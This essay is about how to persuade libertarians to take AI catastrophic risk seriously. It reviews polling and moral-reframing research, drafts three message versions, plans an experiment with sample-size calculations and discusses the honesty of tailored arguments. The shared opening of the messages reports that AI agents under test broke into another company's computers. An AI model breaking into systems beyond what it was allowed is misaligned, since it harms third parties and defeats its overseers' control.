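Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favour regulating AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, from February and March 2026, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much.

None of this shows what libertarians think. The Annenberg survey questioned 1,330 people and divides them by party. About 106 of them answered "too much". If one in ten respondents was a libertarian, the sample included 133 libertarians, so all or none of those 106 people could have been libertarians. Even if the pollsters had asked respondents whether they were libertarians, results for a group of 133 would have a margin of error of more than eight percentage points.

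Some polls don't let libertarians identify themselves. Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asked voters about AI in 2025 and offered them five political labels, from very conservative to very liberal. Libertarians don't fit on that scale. Those in a study by Iyer and colleagues placed themselves to the right of conservatives on economic questions and well to their left on social ones. Polls about AI that report libertarians separately are hard to find.

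Two results give an advocate some indirect encouragement. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment didn't predict how worried people were about AI. And in a February poll by the free-speech group FIRE (2026), 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about everyday uses of AI, and 72% were at least somewhat concerned about government regulation of it. At least 44% must therefore have had both worries, which is roughly the position of a libertarian who accepts that AI is dangerous but doesn't trust the state to deal with it.

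Responses may also depend on how the remedy is worded. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that most Americans want to penalise AI companies for harms. A libertarian can support penalties without supporting a regulator, so a poll only about "regulation" could fail to record that support.

### Whether it helps to argue from the audience's values

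In what psychologists call moral reframing, a speaker argues for a policy by appealing to values that the audience holds but the speaker may not. For example, an environmentalist talking to conservatives might describe pollution as contaminating a pure country rather than hurting the poor.

*Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) reviews the evidence on moral reframing and finds it generally positive. In one experiment, a message about purity raised conservatives' support for protecting the environment to the level of liberals'. In another, videos about masks weakened conservatives' objections to wearing them, and the effect lasted at least a week. Canvassers also increased support for abortion by fitting their conversations to each person's values.

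But the review also cites five studies in which reframing failed or only partly worked, and another failure has appeared since. In 2016 Wolsko and colleagues reported that an appeal to patriotism, authority and purity made conservatives more pro-environmental. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, tried to replicate this result with a preregistered method and analysis. Conservative wording didn't close the gap between liberals and conservatives in either of their two studies, according to *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications.

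Defenders of reframing suggest that some of the failed messages were badly written. They may be right, but people could say the same of any message after it fails. It's fair to conclude that reframing sometimes works but nobody can reliably predict when.

It is even harder to say whether it would work on libertarians. The experiments in the review are about liberals and conservatives, and the conservative messages use loyalty, authority and purity, on which libertarians score low. AI is also an awkward case because the advocate would be appealing to liberty, the value libertarians care about most, to justify restricting a company, which people who hold that value usually oppose. An appeal to patriotism in support of clean rivers involves no such conflict.

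No published experiment seems to have compared how libertarians, or anyone else, respond to AI risk when it is described in terms of consent, rights or externalities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes the closest study, a survey of an audience before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Such a survey can show that people changed their answers, but not which argument caused the change or whether they were just being polite to the speaker.

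### One message in three versions

The versions below differ only in the middle. All three open with the same facts:

> In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt. But AI companies are building more powerful systems, and many researchers think there is a real chance that one of these systems will kill a great many people.

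They all close with the same request:

> A company whose AI has already broken into someone else's computers should have to show a court how it will contain its next model before training it.

The request is deliberately limited to a court order against a company that has already trespassed. An advocate may want much more, but some of the principles in the middle of the argument don't support a larger request.

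The version based on the harm principle continues:

> You should be free to run your own life, even if other people think you run it badly. That freedom doesn't include putting strangers in danger. For example, we stop a drunk pilot before he takes off instead of waiting to see whether he crashes.

This assumes the danger is serious enough for society to consider stepping in. A reader could reply that sober pilots also put strangers in danger, and that AI may save more people than it kills. The second sentence is the most likely to put readers off, because taken literally it forbids driving. "Serious danger for no good reason" would be more accurate but less punchy, and readers would then argue about whether the reason is good.

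The non-aggression version continues:

> Nobody may use force against you or your property, whether he is a burglar, an official or an engineer. If a man plays Russian roulette with your head while you sleep, he has attacked you even if the gun doesn't go off. An AI company that gambles with your life without your consent is doing the same thing.

The whole argument depends on the premise that a risk can violate someone's rights before anyone gets hurt. A follower of Rothbard will reply that the company hasn't attacked anybody. He will probably stop reading at the last sentence, because it treats the premise he disputes as obvious. The word "official" helps a little because it implies that the writer would apply the rule to the government too, so she should use it only if that's true.

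The externality version continues:

> A factory that dumps waste into a river keeps the profit and leaves the damage to the people downstream. An AI company that risks a disaster does the same. Its investors gain if all goes well, but if there is a disaster, no company is rich enough to compensate everyone it harms.

The premise is that the company leaves a cost unpaid and that no private arrangement can cover it. A free-market reader will ask why the company can't buy insurance, or suspect that the writer invented the externality to justify a restriction she already wanted. The second sentence is the weakest because nobody can measure the chance of an AI disaster the way a chemist can measure waste in a river. The ending is also jarring because the complaint is about an unpaid cost, but the proposed remedy is a court order instead of a payment. The argument therefore depends on the reader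 accepting that nobody could pay the cost.

### Signs that a message is failing

| What goes wrong | How to notice it |
|---|---|
| The remedy is larger than the premise | The message describes one company's break-in and asks for a worldwide halt. Readers agree with every step and then ask why the victim can't just sue. |
| The principle condemns too much | The main sentence still makes sense with "cars" in place of "AI". |
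| The argument changes principle halfway | It begins with rights, then answers an objection by multiplying deaths by a probability. |
| Other complaints creep in | Lost jobs or biased software appear in the same list as mass death. |
| A percentage replaces an explanation | Readers argue about the survey and never get to the danger. |
| The speaker borrows the vocabulary | She calls AI training "aggression" but can't say what else the principle forbids. |

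A libertarian can easily test whether a speaker has borrowed the word "aggression" for the occasion by asking her whether taxation is aggression too. If she laughs, he will know that she has, and he will probably doubt the rest of what she says. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla suggest that a reframed message may work only if the speaker seems to respect the audience's values, and may otherwise look deceitful. An advocate who isn't a libertarian can avoid this problem by saying so at the start and using her own words for her own views.

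### How to test the three versions

An experimenter would first ask people about their politics, with "libertarian" among the options, and then randomly assign each libertarian to read one of the three messages or a control text. The control should keep the same opening and closing but replace the argument with a neutral paragraph about how the break-in worked. If the control group read about gardening, the experimenter could mistake an effect of the Hugging Face news for an effect of the principle.

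The questions afterwards need to separate several things that an overall measure of support would run together:

- whether it wrongs people to expose them to a serious risk without asking, even if nothing happens
- whether AI companies are in fact doing this
- how likely an AI catastrophe is
- whether the reader supports a court order, compulsory insurance, a licence or a halt, with a separate answer for each

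If agreement with the first two rises but support for every remedy stays flat, the philosophical argument has persuaded readers, and the obstacle is distrust of whoever would enforce the rule. If support for a remedy rises without more agreement with the principle, something else in the text caused the increase.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people how far they agree, from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". Reusing this question would allow comparison with the general public, but it shouldn't be the main measure here, because a libertarian who wants courts to punish AI companies severely could truthfully answer 1.

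Readers could also mark the sentence at which they stopped agreeing, which would test the guesses above about which sentences are weakest. The experimenter should question everyone again a month later, ideally after showing them a good counterargument, since a libertarian who cares about the subject will soon come across one.

**The number of people.** Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between one message and the control. By convention, she accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. The number of people she needs in each group is

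*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The two groups together need about 780 libertarians. If one person in ten is a libertarian, the researcher has to approach nearly 8,000 people to find them, and Iyer and colleagues think the true share may be lower.

| What the test is for | Libertarians needed | People to approach |
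|---|---|---|
| One message against the control | 784 | 7,840 |
| Three messages, each against the control | 1,568 | 15,680 |
| The same, with a stricter standard because there are three chances of a false alarm | About 2,090 | About 21,000 |
| One message against another, if they differ by only 0.1 | 3,136 | 31,360 |

The last row matters most to someone who wants to know which version is best. Three reasonable messages with the same facts and the same request will probably differ from one another by less than each differs from the control, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. An ordinary poll of 1,000 or 2,000 people is far too small to show which version is best. If three in ten people don't come back for the follow-up, the experimenter also has to start with about 560 in each group to finish with 392.

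A researcher can keep the cost down by screening people with a question about their politics and paying most of them only for that answer. But if she also shows the messages to some non-libertarians, she can find out whether the non-aggression version suits libertarians in particular or is just better written.

That second possibility is a real danger. Fifteen research teams independently designed studies to test the same five psychological hypotheses, and for four of the five, different teams' materials gave significant results in opposite directions. With only one text per principle, a study can't separate the effect of the principle from the effect of the particular text. Three or four writers, preferably including a libertarian, should therefore each write a set with one text per principle.

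### Whether it is honest to tailor the argument

An advocate who fears an AI catastrophe because of how many people it would kill, and who has never cared about the non-aggression principle, may still want to use the version of the argument that mentions it.

Few people seem to think of appealing to their opponents' values unprompted. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla mention earlier studies in which fewer than 10% of people who had to persuade political opponents did so. In their own study, they offered 249 American liberals two ready-made environmental messages, one liberal and one conservative, to use on a conservative audience, and 73% picked the conservative one, mainly because they expected it to work. Those who didn't tended to say they wanted to be true to their own beliefs. Even those who picked the conservative message felt slightly less comfortable and sincere about it than they would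 have about the liberal one (3.09 against 3.27 on a five-point scale).

Arguing from someone else's premises isn't lying, though discomfort with it is understandable. An atheist can tell a Christian that the Gospels teach concern for the poor without pretending to believe in them. The philosopher John Rawls called this "conjecture" in "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997), and thought it acceptable if the speaker was sincere and not manipulative. In practice this means saying "if you believe nobody may gamble with your life without asking, you should object to this" rather than "as libertarians, we object to this".

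An advocate who argues conditionally from libertarian premises must still believe that the conclusion follows from them. If she privately thinks that a training run invades nobody's property by Rothbard's standards, she shouldn't tell his followers that it does, however well the message performs in an experiment. The most persuasive text in an experiment may contain a bad argument.

She also has to be honest about the remedy. If she wants a worldwide halt but asks libertarians only for a court order because they might agree to it, she is hiding something that matters to them far more than her moral philosophy does. They are entitled to ask where the court order is meant to lead. She can answer that she wants a halt, that she knows their principles don't take them that far, and that she thinks the court order is worth having on its own. Some of them will stop listening. An experimenter could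 find out how many by adding a version that begins "I am not a libertarian, and I want stricter laws than you do", which would require another 392 libertarian participants.
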